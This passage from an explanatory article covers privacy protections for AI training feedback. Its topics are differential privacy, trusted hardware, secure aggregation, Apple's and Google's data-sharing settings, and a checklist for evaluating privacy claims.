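Fake data can still expose a real person's data if part of the program adds no noise. Cheu and colleagues' system chooses its contribution limit automatically, at about the 83rd percentile of what people contribute. To show why this step needs DP, they describe an attack on a version without it. Suppose Ana's upload belongs to either one topic or two, and one of them is embarrassing. The attacker adds 82 fake uploads with one topic each and 17 with two. Ana's upload then falls at the 83rd percentile, so the limit is 1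 or 2 depending on how many topics hers has. Even if the attacker can't see the limit, the amount of noise in the results reveals it. Their system therefore finds the percentile with DP, using a separate random sample of the uploads.

### Objections to trusting the hardware

The main objection is that TEEs have flaws. An operator who can't read the sealed memory may still observe side channels, such as the length of an encrypted upload, how long the program takes, or which parts of memory it uses. A program that takes longer on certain conversations could reveal something about them. Cheu and colleagues say their system doesn't yet protect against such leaks. They also assume that the chip maker and the operator don't collude.

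Google cryptographers Gascón and Raykova write in *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (2026) that researchers regularly discover side-channel weaknesses in TEEs and will probably find new ones. Their answer is to run a secure aggregation protocol inside the TEE. Each phone sends one encrypted message, and committees of phones help decrypt only the noisy total. An attacker who breaks the TEE's protections still sees no individual data. Google plans to use this protocol to measure how well Android's on-device safety features work. The system currently handles only sums, so it could count votes on a ballot but could not run a training program on raw comparisons.

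Another objection is that raw data leaves the phone, which federated learning originally promised to avoid. Daly and colleagues reply that users gain more control than they lose, because they can know in advance every program that may read their data. In the old system, users could not check what the server did. Daly and colleagues also define federated learning by privacy principles like these instead of by where the computation happens.

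That reply is convincing only while the hardware works. If the hardware fails, the operator may be able to read the prompts and answers of everyone whose keys still exist. Deleting keys limits the damage, but the key service depends partly on the operator's clock, and Cheu and colleagues call the time limit "best-effort".

| | Secure aggregation with noise on phones | Training in a TEE |
|---|---|---|
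| What leaves the phone | A masked vote or update | Encrypted prompts, answers and choices |
| Work for the phone | Counting votes or training a model | Encrypting and uploading |
| Effect of fake phones | They can remove most of the noise | The noise stays the same |
| If the main protection fails | The server sees individual votes or updates | The operator may see whole conversations |
| Whom people have to trust | Enough other phones or committee members | The chip maker and whoever reviews the program |

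The risk of exposing conversations matters less for a cloud chatbot, whose operator already has them. Uploading a conversation creates a new risk when the assistant runs entirely on the user's phone.

### What companies do with feedback now

The large developers mostly rely on consent and removing identifiers. OpenAI and Anthropic collect the whole conversation when a user rates an answer, and Anthropic removes the user's ID before using it.

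In September 2026, Apple began asking users for permission to use their interactions with Siri, Dictation and Translate to improve its foundation models, the large models behind its AI features. According to Miller (2026), in *iOS 27 adds new opt-in setting for sharing data*, people who turn on the new Siri see a screen with the choices "Share Audio and Text" and "Not Now". Apple already collected these data from people who agreed, but used them only for features such as Siri and Dictation. Tsai (2026), in *Opting Into Training Siri AI and Apple Foundation Models*, quotes a report that calls the change a reversal, because Apple had said it did not need customers' data to train its AI.

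Apple's *Improve Siri and Dictation & Privacy*, dated 26 October 2026, still uses the setting's older name but gives more detail. Apple may keep the data for up to two years, and longer for the small part that people have reviewed. Only Apple employees may listen to the audio, but the policy doesn't extend this limit to written transcripts. Reviewers may also see related information, such as the names of the user's contacts. Apple attaches a random identifier to the data, and the identifier changes several times an hour.

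The changing identifier makes it harder to connect Ana's requests. It also prevents Apple's servers from limiting each person's total contribution, so the phone would have to count her contributions to support a user-level DP guarantee. The policy doesn't mention differential privacy. In *iCloud Analytics & Privacy*, Apple promises to analyse account data, including snippets of email, only after applying techniques such as differential privacy. Apple therefore already uses such techniques for some statistics, but people who agree to help train Siri share readable text.

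Declining does not stop all data collection. Apple's *Siri, Dictation & Privacy* states that the company stores transcripts of Siri interactions by default and may review some of them.

Google announced a privacy setting on 30 November 2026. MacTechNews' *Mehr Kontrolle für Nutzer* reports that people will be able to keep their search history without allowing Google to train AI on it. The setting covers Search, Maps, Shopping and other services, and Google will introduce it over the coming months. It doesn't limit what a model can reveal about people who agree to training.

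### A checklist for judging a privacy claim

A developer who announces that it collects feedback "with differential privacy" has told users very little. These questions help to establish what the claim means:

1. What is the privacy unit, and what period does it cover? In the system that Cheu and colleagues describe, the unit is one upload, so the guarantee is weaker for someone who uploads often. For preference data, the answer should also state whether the unit includes the prompt or only the label.

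2. What are ε and δ? Xu, in *Advances in private training for production on-device language models*, gives a common rule of thumb that ε = 10 is reasonable and ε = 1 is strong, provided δ is small. But ε = 10 is a very loose bound, so calling it reasonable relies on experience with actual attacks as well as on the definition. A claim without both numbers is impossible to evaluate.

3. What does the total include? It should cover all training rounds, any private data used to choose settings, and every model released. If Google trained three successive English models on the same people's data at ρ = 0.215 each, the total would be 0.645, slightly more than for the single older model. The developer should also disclose any use of the same conversations outside the private system.

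4. Who adds the noise, and who could leave it out? The answer determines whether users have to trust the operator, the other phones or the hardware. If phones add the noise, the developer should say how many of them have to be honest.

5. Who can check the code? Outsiders should be able to read the source code, build the program themselves and confirm that its fingerprint matches the one in the public log. It also helps to know whether an independent expert has actually done this. On the phone, someone has to check the software that applies the contribution limit or verifies the log before uploading.

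6. Has anyone tried to extract the data? An auditor could invent 1,000 comparisons, each from a separate test account, and toss a coin for each one to decide whether to include it in the training. A second person, who doesn't know the results of the coin tosses, then studies the reward model and guesses which ones it was trained on. If each account has a guarantee of ε = 1 and δ is negligible, that person should be right at most about 73% of the time on average. A success rate of 80% would be strong evidence that the claim is false. A rate near 50% would be reassuring, but it would not prove the claim, because a better attack might succeed.
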